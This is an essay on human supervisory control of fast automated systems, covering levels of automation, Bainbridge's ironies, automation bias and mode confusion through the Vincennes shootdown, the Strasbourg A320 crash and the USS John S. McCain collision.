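# Why human supervisors approve the mistakes of fast automated systems

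## What it means to supervise an automated system

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way for much of a flight, as do operators in power stations and chemical plants, the crews of air-defence systems and, more recently, people who hand work to AI agents. These agents are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by editing files or running commands. Part of the supervisor's job is to catch the machine's mistakes. Researchers have warned since at least the early 1980s that people are poorly placed to do this, and it is hardest when the machine works faster than anyone can check.

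A soldier at the console of a Patriot battery, a ground-based American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, supervises an automated system. The battery's computer tracks an object on radar, classifies it as a threat and prepares to fire. In automatic mode, the missile launches unless the soldier rejects the computer's decision within about 15 seconds. The object may be a friendly aircraft or a false target, which Patriot radars can produce when several batteries operate close together. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, judges 15 seconds too short to rule out both possibilities by other means.

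### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to supervisory control through space flight. Radio contact with a distant spacecraft can lag by minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it in real time. According to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) in *The Human Side of Automation*, Sheridan proposed splitting control between the people on the ground and the onboard computer. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) took up the same problem for remotely operated underwater vehicles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They thought a fully autonomous machine was beyond the engineering of the day, so they described a range of ways a person and a computer could divide a decision. Later writers usually reproduce the range as a list of ten levels, roughly as follows.

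| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when the person asks |
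| 9 | Acts, and itself selects whether to report |
| 10 | Acts alone and takes no account of the person |

At level 5, the machine cannot act until a person approves, which engineers and lawyers call having a human in the loop. At level 6, the human is "on the loop", and the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. A person's silence therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

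In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch, while in its automatic mode the operator can only veto one. The mode determines which mistake can follow when an operator is unsure what a radar track is and does nothing. In semi-automatic mode nothing launches, and an incoming missile may get through. In automatic mode the interceptor launches and may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Neither mode guarantees a check, since an operator can press "approve" as thoughtlessly as they can let a countdown run out. Approving a machine's output without a check that could have changed the decision is usually called rubber-stamping.

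The familiar wording of level 6, "a restricted time to veto", also comes from the condensed list and differs from the original. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the three-page table of 1978 and found that its level 6 had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it". Fifteen seconds is a restricted time, but whether it is plenty depends on what the operator needs to find out. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the 1978 entry contains no function by which the human would stop anything.

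Sheridan and Verplank meant the levels to apply to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken them. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he wrote in 2018 that he had never intended them as "a prescription for designing automation". Real supervisors seldom face one step at a time. In a simulation described by Cummings and colleagues, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles. With 16 missiles, their performance and grasp of the situation fell significantly at both low and high tempo. Studies of air traffic control found a similar limit at around 16 aircraft. A person who could use a veto well when supervising one missile may use it poorly when supervising 16.

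Johnson and colleagues raise a further objection. A computer that only offers options sits near the bottom of the list of automation levels, where it looks harmless. But if the computer filters the options, and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is far from clear that the person holds the power in the relationship. This applies to any decision-support system, which is software that ranks, filters or recommends while a person formally decides. We can tell from the level of automation who acts last, but very little about who knows what.

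### Bainbridge's ironies

A list of levels also doesn't show whether people can still do their share of the work after years of watching a machine do the rest. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process plants, argued that often they cannot. Her paper begins with a plant designer who regards operators as unreliable, and so automates as much of their work as possible but must leave them whatever nobody knows how to automate. The operators therefore keep the rare and difficult cases but lose the routine work that used to prepare them for those cases.

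Operators who stop controlling a process by hand lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new output with a few well-timed actions, while someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. The out-of-practice operator also can't tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own correction. Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

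Even an expert operator can lack awareness of the present situation. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take over from a machine has not had this time to prepare, and so can act quickly only "on the basis of minimum information". The supervisor needs time to check and think before making a decision that depends on the state of the whole plant.

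Supervisors cannot be expected to pay constant attention to an automated system. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950, which found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

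The most important argument about fast machines applies even when the operator is fully attentive. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. Bainbridge allowed that the operator might still judge at some higher level whether the computer's decisions are acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement was inadequate, it is not obvious which answer should prevail when the two disagree, so Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task".

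I think "impossible" is too strong as a general claim about supervision, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it.

A soldier does not need to repeat the radar computer's calculations to object that a friendly patrol is due back along that route. But the soldier can only raise this objection after learning about the patrol from a source other than the computer.

For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response rather than better supervision. The paper concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to work by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Three decades later, *The ironies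 of automation still going strong at 30* found that computers had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies Bainbridge described in 1983 remained.

### Names for the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of laboratory experiments, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is following a machine's wrong recommendation when contrary evidence is available, whether the person discounted that evidence or never looked for it.

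*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses road vehicles as an example of omission. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. A related term is complacency, which means paying less attention to the machine. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

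Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a machine matches its reliability in the situation at hand. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do and distrust when it falls short. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, so an operator may distrust a machine and still rely on it because there is no time to do anything else.

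Mode confusion is believing a machine is in one operating mode when it is in another, so that the same input does something unexpected. For example, an operator who wrongly believes that a Patriot battery is in semi-automatic mode may think that doing nothing withholds consent to a launch, when it actually lets the launch go ahead.

### Three ways for approval to fail

Explaining an accident by saying that the operator trusted the machine too much conflates several failures with different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

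In the plainest case, the machine is wrong, evidence of the error is available, and the person approves anyway. Time pressure makes this more likely, but it also happens when nobody has to decide within seconds, as at the UK Post Office. A faulty accounting system there led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues note that users of the system accepted its errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, preferring to believe that hundreds of postmasters had committed theft and fraud.

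A person can also misread a machine's correct output, by attaching a number on the screen to the wrong object or drawing a conclusion the number does not support. Making the machine more accurate will not help with this, although a better display might. This is not automation bias, because the operator is not deferring to what the machine actually produced.

Finally, a person may approve an output with no independent information about it. Everything on the screen comes from the machine under review, perhaps already filtered and ranked, and there is no second sensor, document or colleague to consult. If the machine is wrong, the display will be wrong in the same way, and studying it carefully will only confirm the error. Blaming automation bias is again misleading, because a commission error requires available contrary evidence, and this person has none. They need another source of information,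 and more training in vigilance would not help.

Some accidents involve both missing information and a wrong conclusion drawn from the information available. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. As Cummings and colleagues recount, the controllers had no indication that the valve was stuck and no instrument that measured the coolant level in the core. While hundreds of alarms went off, they wrongly inferred that this level was acceptable from the coolant level in the pressurizer, another part of the system.

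### The test of a real check

A supervisor's approval is a real check if the supervisor could have reached a different conclusion with the information and time available. If not, the approval is a formality, however conscientious the supervisor was.

A reviewer makes the approved decisions more reliable than the machine alone only if the reviewer is more likely to veto a wrong output than a right one. Suppose a machine is right in 95 cases out of 100. If the reviewer approves everything, all five errors get through, and the approved decisions are exactly as reliable as the machine alone. If the reviewer stops three of the errors and blocks nothing correct, 95 of the 97 approved decisions are right, or about 98%. Vetoing cases at random would, on average, leave the figure at 95%. A count of vetoes therefore proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer of a very good machine may hardly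 ever refuse, and a careless one may occasionally refuse for no good reason.

Whether a supervisor's veto is a real check depends on the particular doubt as well as on the job. A Patriot operator with 15 seconds and no outside source cannot find out whether an unexpected track is a friendly aircraft, so the veto is not a real check on that point. The same operator, told an hour earlier to expect a friendly aircraft on that course, might well stop the launch. The supervisor must also be able to use the veto in practice, which a reviewer with enough time and evidence still cannot do if superiors punish every refusal.

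A supervisor who passes the test has the time and information to disagree with a machine, but may still disagree wrongly. This again raises Bainbridge's question of whose answer should prevail. Kahn and colleagues attribute the harm in one of their cases, involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system, to a bias against the automation.

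## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

Kahn and colleagues had in mind the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly from take-off, recording a steady climb and a civilian identification code. But the crew told their captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. They had misread correct data, so this is not a case of someone approving a machine's mistake.

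Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had the ship's data tapes, which logged many of the buttons operators pressed and the aircraft's movements second by second. It had no recording of the main internal voice circuit, so it had to rely on the crew's memories of what they told each other.

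Aegis links a long-range radar to the ship's missiles and to computers that keep a file on each object the radar detects. It can follow several hundred objects at once and share the data with other ships. It could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Fogarty report that it had never been advertised as able to. The crew made that judgement in the combat information centre, the room from which a captain commands the ship in battle. The Navy still relies on Aegis, and another Aegis cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own fighters in 2024.

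### From take-off to launch

Flight 655 took off for Dubai at 10:17 Iranian time, 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by airlines and the Iranian military. Four minutes before the takeoff, the Vincennes, under Captain Will Rogers, had opened fire on Iranian gunboats. The table below follows the Fogarty report's timeline and gives distances in nautical miles from the ship.

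| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet, civilian code | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for any flight from Iran |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code | Announced a possible F-14 after seeing a military code |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
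| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began reporting a descent to the captain late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Turned the firing key at 10:24:05 |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft as a possible threat. His superior, the regional commander Rear Admiral Anthony Less, had already agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data link, so what he knew about the aircraft came from the ship that was proposing to shoot at it. The Fogarty report judged Less's decision correct, citing his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. But his approval was not a real check on the identification, because he had no information that could have shown the "F-14"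 to be an airliner.

The crew's version also became the first official one. Crowe initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported Fogarty's finding that it had been climbing inside the corridor. The ship's report that day gave an altitude of 7,800 feet. According to the Fogarty report, the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea, so the crew had seen after the launch at least some of what they remembered seeing before it.

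### The military code

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio exchange in which a ship sends a query and an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Both civilian and military aircraft reply in what the Navy calls Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 the whole time it was in the air. But at about 10:20, the sailor responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s.

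Fogarty concluded that the sailor had attributed another aircraft's reply to the airliner. The sailor's IFF indicator picked up replies only from a chosen range. When he selected the airliner on his screen, the indicator was set to the area around Bandar Abbas. He had to move it by hand to follow the airliner, but he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have produced the reply. The main Aegis computer, which matched IFF replies to individual aircraft, never recorded a Mode II reply from Flight 655.

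Within the same minute another operator tagged the aircraft "F-14" on a large shared screen. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who kept the air picture up to date, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so this did not prove the aircraft was civilian. The Mode II reading never came back, but the tag stayed. When one officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement went on.

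The airline schedule could have prompted more doubt. Cox, director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* (2018) that a sailor looked for the flight and reported that there was none. Cox blames the dark room, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. Shuger, in *Why did the Navy shoot down 290 civilians?*, points out that nobody had put the day's flights on a status board or in the computer beforehand, so the crew had to search hundreds of printed pages with six minutes left.

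### The reported descent

The large screens in the combat information centre could show an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. Operators read altitude from a small text display at their consoles. It showed only the current altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare it with an earlier reading.

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began calling out that it was descending, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. The Fogarty report did not establish why. It suggested that he might have confused range with altitude on his display, or called out only the falling range, which listeners mistook for altitude. Three other crew members also reported a descent, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If they were repeating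 what they had heard on the circuit, their reports did not confirm his.

Rogers's air-defence adviser, who sat beside him, told him as fact that the aircraft was descending. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement that a quick look at the display directly in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. This testimony is the best support for Kahn and colleagues' diagnosis of a bias against the automation. But the reports he trusted were supposed to be readings of Aegis data, so he seems to have trusted the people relaying the numbers too much, rather than particularly distrusted the computer.

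The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home* reports that a panel of Navy investigators recommended a letter of censure for the officer coordinating the ship's anti-aircraft systems, but Crowe and the defence secretary overruled it. Cox writes that Fogarty himself recommended no disciplinary action.

Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and kept his screen on the surface fight. At 10:20 one of his two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment across the room. Rogers had caused some of this pressure himself. Cox relates that he had gone back towards the gunboats at full speed after one fired near his helicopter, and had entered Iranian waters against standing orders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, Commander David Carlson, captain of the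 nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that other officers called the Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressiveness.

### Track number 4474

The reported descent may have had another source. Ships in the area shared radar information over a data link, identifying each aircraft by a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, and the Sides numbered it 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and released 4474 without alerting its operators. Another ship then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

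Rogers later said that as the airliner neared 20 miles he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" By his account, an operator typed in the number and replied that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. The reply would have been accurate, but about the wrong aircraft. Cox presents this mix-up as fact. Dotterway (1992) argues for it in a Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, using interviews with Rogers and data from the Fogarty report.

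The tapes partly support the story. At 10:22 one operator called up track number 4474 for five seconds, when the system was tracking that aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, but the airliner never went much above 385. The Fogarty report states that no track-number mix-up occurred, but it established only that the number 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. That does not rule out the possibility that somebody looked up 4474.

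The reused number cannot explain all of the crew's errors. It dropped out of the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, but the tactical information coordinator was still reporting a descent when the ship fired its missiles. Dotterway's statistics are also weaker than they look. She compared the crew's remembered altitudes with the tapes, removed the memories that roughly matched, and found that the rest formed a fairly clean descending line. Keeping only the memories that disagreed with the tapes could produce much of that pattern without a second aircraft. The mix-up probably contributed to the confusion, but the evidence does not show that it caused the final reports of a descent.

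### The captain of the Sides

Carlson had heard the Vincennes identify the aircraft as an F-14. He ordered radio warnings, then aimed a missile radar at it, which would normally make a fighter with a radar-warning receiver react. The aircraft did not react. His own radar showed it climbing gradually, and his ship detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from an F-14. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, he did not pass this on because he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

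Carlson was right about the equipment. But good radar data did not guarantee that the Vincennes crew had read them correctly, and a short message from him would have given Rogers an opinion from outside his own crew. Communication was also poor within the Sides. Two of its sailors identified the aircraft as a commercial flight and recalled telling the officer in charge of tactics, who did not remember hearing it.

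The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes, not the Sides, and much of what he knew fitted an attacker as well as an airliner. He found its silence suspicious, but the Navy's briefing for ships entering the Gulf had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military distress frequency, which carried most of the warnings. He also found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, which was 20 miles wide but appeared on the ship's display as a single line. He knew that no F-14 emissions had been detected, but also that an F-14 could fly with its radar off. Standing guidance warned that a suicide attack would probably come from an aircraft behaving normally.

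The senior officers who reviewed the Fogarty report disagreed about whether the altitude error affected the decision to fire. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more plausible, because Rogers was still responding to evidence. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but held off because there were no matching electronic emissions. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his computer system.

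### Stress, recognition or bad design

Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's medical corps to explain why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort evidence to fit a situation they expect. The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate Stark the year before. The experts suggested that once the tactical information coordinator believed he was watching an F-14, he began to report what an attacking F-14 would do.

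This is plausible but hard to test, because the experts arrived after the hearings had ended and there was no voice recording to compare with the tapes. Expectation alone also doesn't explain the timing, since the crew had believed the aircraft was an F-14 for more than three minutes before Rogers began receiving incorrect altitudes. Rising stress as the aircraft came closer might explain the delay. Dotterway accepts that there was stress but thinks it mattered less than the failure to tell two aircraft apart.

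The psychologist Gary Klein's "recognition-primed" model of rapid decisions offers another way to understand the crew's thinking. In the model, which he set out in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993), people recognise a situation as typical of a kind they know. Klein (2008) recalls that field researchers found Navy commanders, nuclear plant operators and others using their experience to recognise what sort of situation they were in, which suggested what to do. The researchers did not find them listing and comparing options. An aircraft with a military code, leaving a military airfield during a gunfight and flying straight at the ship, looks like an attack.

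*"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007), a blog post about Klein's book *Sources of Power*, reports the book's observation that some specialists treat the case as a plain example of people seeing what they expect. In Klein's recognition model, competent people normally cope by categorising quickly, which goes wrong when the cues are bad. Carlson also made a fast judgement from experience, but his cues included a climb he could see on his own radar. The model explains well why the F-14 label was so convincing, but it explains less well why someone would read a rising number as a falling one.

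In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding looks for the cause in how the Pentagon had bought the software years earlier. Military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements first, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators test it near the end. Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely in three ways. Interfaces are confusing because users had little say in them. Designers miss hazards they would have noticed by watching people use the system. And by the time operators find a problem, changing the design is too expensive.

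Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked for the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, wanted the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalls screaming at his boss over it, but the display still lacked the indicator in 1988. Jaffe also remembers the Navy reviewing the software requirements in a single meeting that lasted a few hours. A report by Congress's audit office, based on interviews finished before the shootdown, found many limitations in the testing of Aegis. In some tests, crews could work out roughly when and from where a threat would appear.

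Ding's argument is useful because it concerns something the Navy could have fixed. A climb indicator on the large screen would have shown everyone that the shouted reports were wrong. An indicator on the consoles might not have helped, because the air-defence adviser did not look at the number already there. The Jaffe episode also suggests that a contractor can ignore an experienced user on its own staff, so consulting users earlier would not have been enough unless they had some power to insist on changes. The false F-14 label came from a separate design flaw, an IFF indicator that did not follow the selected aircraft. On balance, the display and the IFF indicator made the mistakes possible, and expectation and pressure kept most people from questioning them.

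### What the Navy did next

The Fogarty report recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF indicator follow a selected aircraft. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also asked for research into how stress affects crews on ships with systems as complex as Aegis, and Crist wanted battle simulations to measure those effects.

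The Navy's main research response was a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which ran through much of the 1990s. Its researchers put combat information centre teams through simulated air-defence problems with ambiguous aircraft and little time. They worked on training, including ways for teams to practise sharing information and review their own mistakes after an exercise. They also built and tested prototype displays for commanders. One showed an aircraft's recent movements, including its altitude, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against a hostile identification side by side.

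## Mode confusion in the cockpit and on a ship's bridge

In mode confusion, operators misread the machine they are controlling, whereas the Vincennes crew misread correct data about somebody else's aircraft. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats mode confusion as a joint breakdown that requires both an operator who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in different modes. Caps lock is a familiar example. It is harmless because the wrong letters appear at once and only the user can switch it on.

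An airliner's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route almost from take-off to landing, can change modes without the pilot's command. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb, the system switches from the pilot's chosen mode to one that protects the airspeed. It also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. The cockpit displays show these changes as short abbreviations, which are easy to miss when the pilot isn't expecting a change.

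A pilot's command can also change the mode as a side effect. An Indian A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990 after its pilot unknowingly put it into "open descent", according to Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. In that mode the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by losing height. Pilots could select it deliberately, but they could also trigger it by choosing a lower target altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, too late to recover with the engines idling.

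### What airline pilots knew about their autopilots

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied how pilots coped with the 737-300's flight management system. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking for occasions when the system had surprised them, and 135 replied. The replies included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Pilots who had been surprised were probably more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of the kinds of surprises pilots had than of how often they had them.

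The researchers also watched 10 crews train on the aircraft over 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon learned recipes for standard tasks, but many still struggled with unfamiliar situations in the last sessions.

For their third study, Sarter and Woods put 20 pilots, one at a time, through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown with such cockpits, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. One of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

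Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of the loss was that some symbols disappeared from the display, and some pilots who were looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice. Only three of the 20 pilots could name all three ways of leaving the automatic approach mode, and seven could not name any. A pilot might need to leave the mode immediately if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft.

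The take-off result may overstate the danger. The pilots described what they would do instead of doing it, and a pilot with a hand on the throttles might feel them move. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots would hold the throttles back if they did not expect them to advance. Experience helped with some mistakes. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant remarked afterwards. Such gaps can persist because a pilot can fly for years using a few familiar modes.

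### Strasbourg, 1992

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The captain had planned to follow a radio beam down towards one end of the runway, then circle round and land from the other end. This would have meant waiting for departing traffic, so the crew agreed to approach from the landing end instead, where they had to set the descent themselves. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61.

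The captain noted that the descent angle should be 3.3 degrees. Pilots could give the A320's autopilot either an angle or a vertical speed, using the same knob and small display window. The window would show "-3.3" in angle mode and "-33" in vertical-speed mode, where it meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

An aircraft's descent rate is its horizontal speed multiplied by the tangent of its descent angle. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.058, so at a typical final approach speed of 140 knots, or 14,200 feet per minute, the aircraft descends at about 820 feet per minute. A descent at 3,300 feet per minute is four times the intended rate, at an angle of about 13 degrees. The Air Inter aircraft was flying faster, at 192 knots 28 seconds before impact, but even at that speed the intended rate, ignoring wind, would have been only about 1,100 feet per minute. The aircraft hit the mountain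 59 seconds after starting down from 5,000 feet. On the intended path it would still have been more than 1,000 feet above the point of impact.

The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) explains how a busy pilot could make this mistake. The pilot turned the knob to set the number and pulled it to start the descent, in almost one continuous movement. Before that, the pilot had to press a button some distance away to select the mode. People under pressure tend to skip preliminary steps like this one. The window showed the mode, but in letters about a third the size of the digits.

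Airbus taught pilots to check every selection on the main flight display, but this display did not show the vertical speed or angle they had selected. It did show the active mode, in an abbreviation that a pilot had to look at directly to read. The display also included the flight director, whose bars show whether the aircraft is following its instructions. In vertical-speed mode the bars would have been centred, since the autopilot was correctly following the crew's selection.

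Other instruments showed that something was wrong. The vertical-speed indicator must have turned amber about 40 seconds before impact. The captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why it had sped up. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway after a turn left them to one side of the approach path. They had met for the first time that day and communicated badly, and the co-pilot made none of the six mode-change announcements that company procedures required.

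The flight recorder did not store the values the crew selected or some of the autopilot's modes, so the investigators could not confirm the error. The US Federal Aviation Administration's accident study *Airbus A320-111* reports that they considered a misunderstanding about the vertical mode "quite probable" and a fault in the control unit "very improbable". According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, they also judged that the design of the controls could have contributed, though they could not show that it had caused this crash. The evidence against the design comes more from other flights. Pilots often made this type of error in A320 training, and crews on two similar flights learned that they were in the wrong descent mode only when a ground-proximity alarm, which Air Inter's A320s did not have, went off.

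### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the crowded Singapore Strait. The destroyer's crew used touchscreens to steer and set the engine power. According to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the captain ordered the helmsman to keep the steering while a second sailor, the lee helmsman, took over the throttles at another console. During the handover, one of the sailors accidentally transferred the steering as well.

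The lee helmsman's console now controlled the steering, so the helmsman could no longer steer and thought the steering had failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* that it had worked throughout. Without the rudder orders that had been holding its course, the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker.

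The handover had also changed the throttles from a linked mode, in which one command controls both propellers, to a separate mode. When ordered to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn left faster. Nobody on the bridge was checking how the lee helmsman carried out orders, so nobody noticed the mismatch. Sailors at a backup steering station in the stern then briefly moved the rudder to the left by mistake, delaying the attempt to turn away.

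The ships collided within three minutes of the sudden turn, according to a Singaporean investigation described in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. Ten sailors on the McCain died and 48 were injured. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds': Deadly USS McCain collision could have been avoided* reports that the crew could have prevented the collision up to half a minute before it happened, but some people on the bridge did not realise it was coming until the ships hit.

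The console had an emergency button that would have restored control of the steering. The NTSB found that pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have avoided the collision, according to findings reprinted by PassageMaker. The Navy's investigators found that nobody on the bridge had proper training in using the console during a steering failure, according to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017). Several sailors on watch had come from another warship with significantly different controls. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between consoles. The lee helmsman was severely fatigued.

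The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures. It lists as a contributing factor the crew's use of the "backup manual" steering mode, which let one console take control without confirmation at the other. The board also found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely. The emphasis on the Navy seems fair because a trained crew could have recovered by pressing one button, though a console that leaves a helmsman unsure who is steering requires a lot of training.

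### Why paying attention was not enough

Supervisors judge a machine by comparing its behaviour with what they expect from the mode they think it is in. If they are wrong about the mode, they can mistake normal behaviour for a fault, as the McCain's helmsman did, or dangerous behaviour for normal, as probably happened with the centred bars at Strasbourg. The McCain's crew was paying attention to the steering but responding to a failure that had not occurred.

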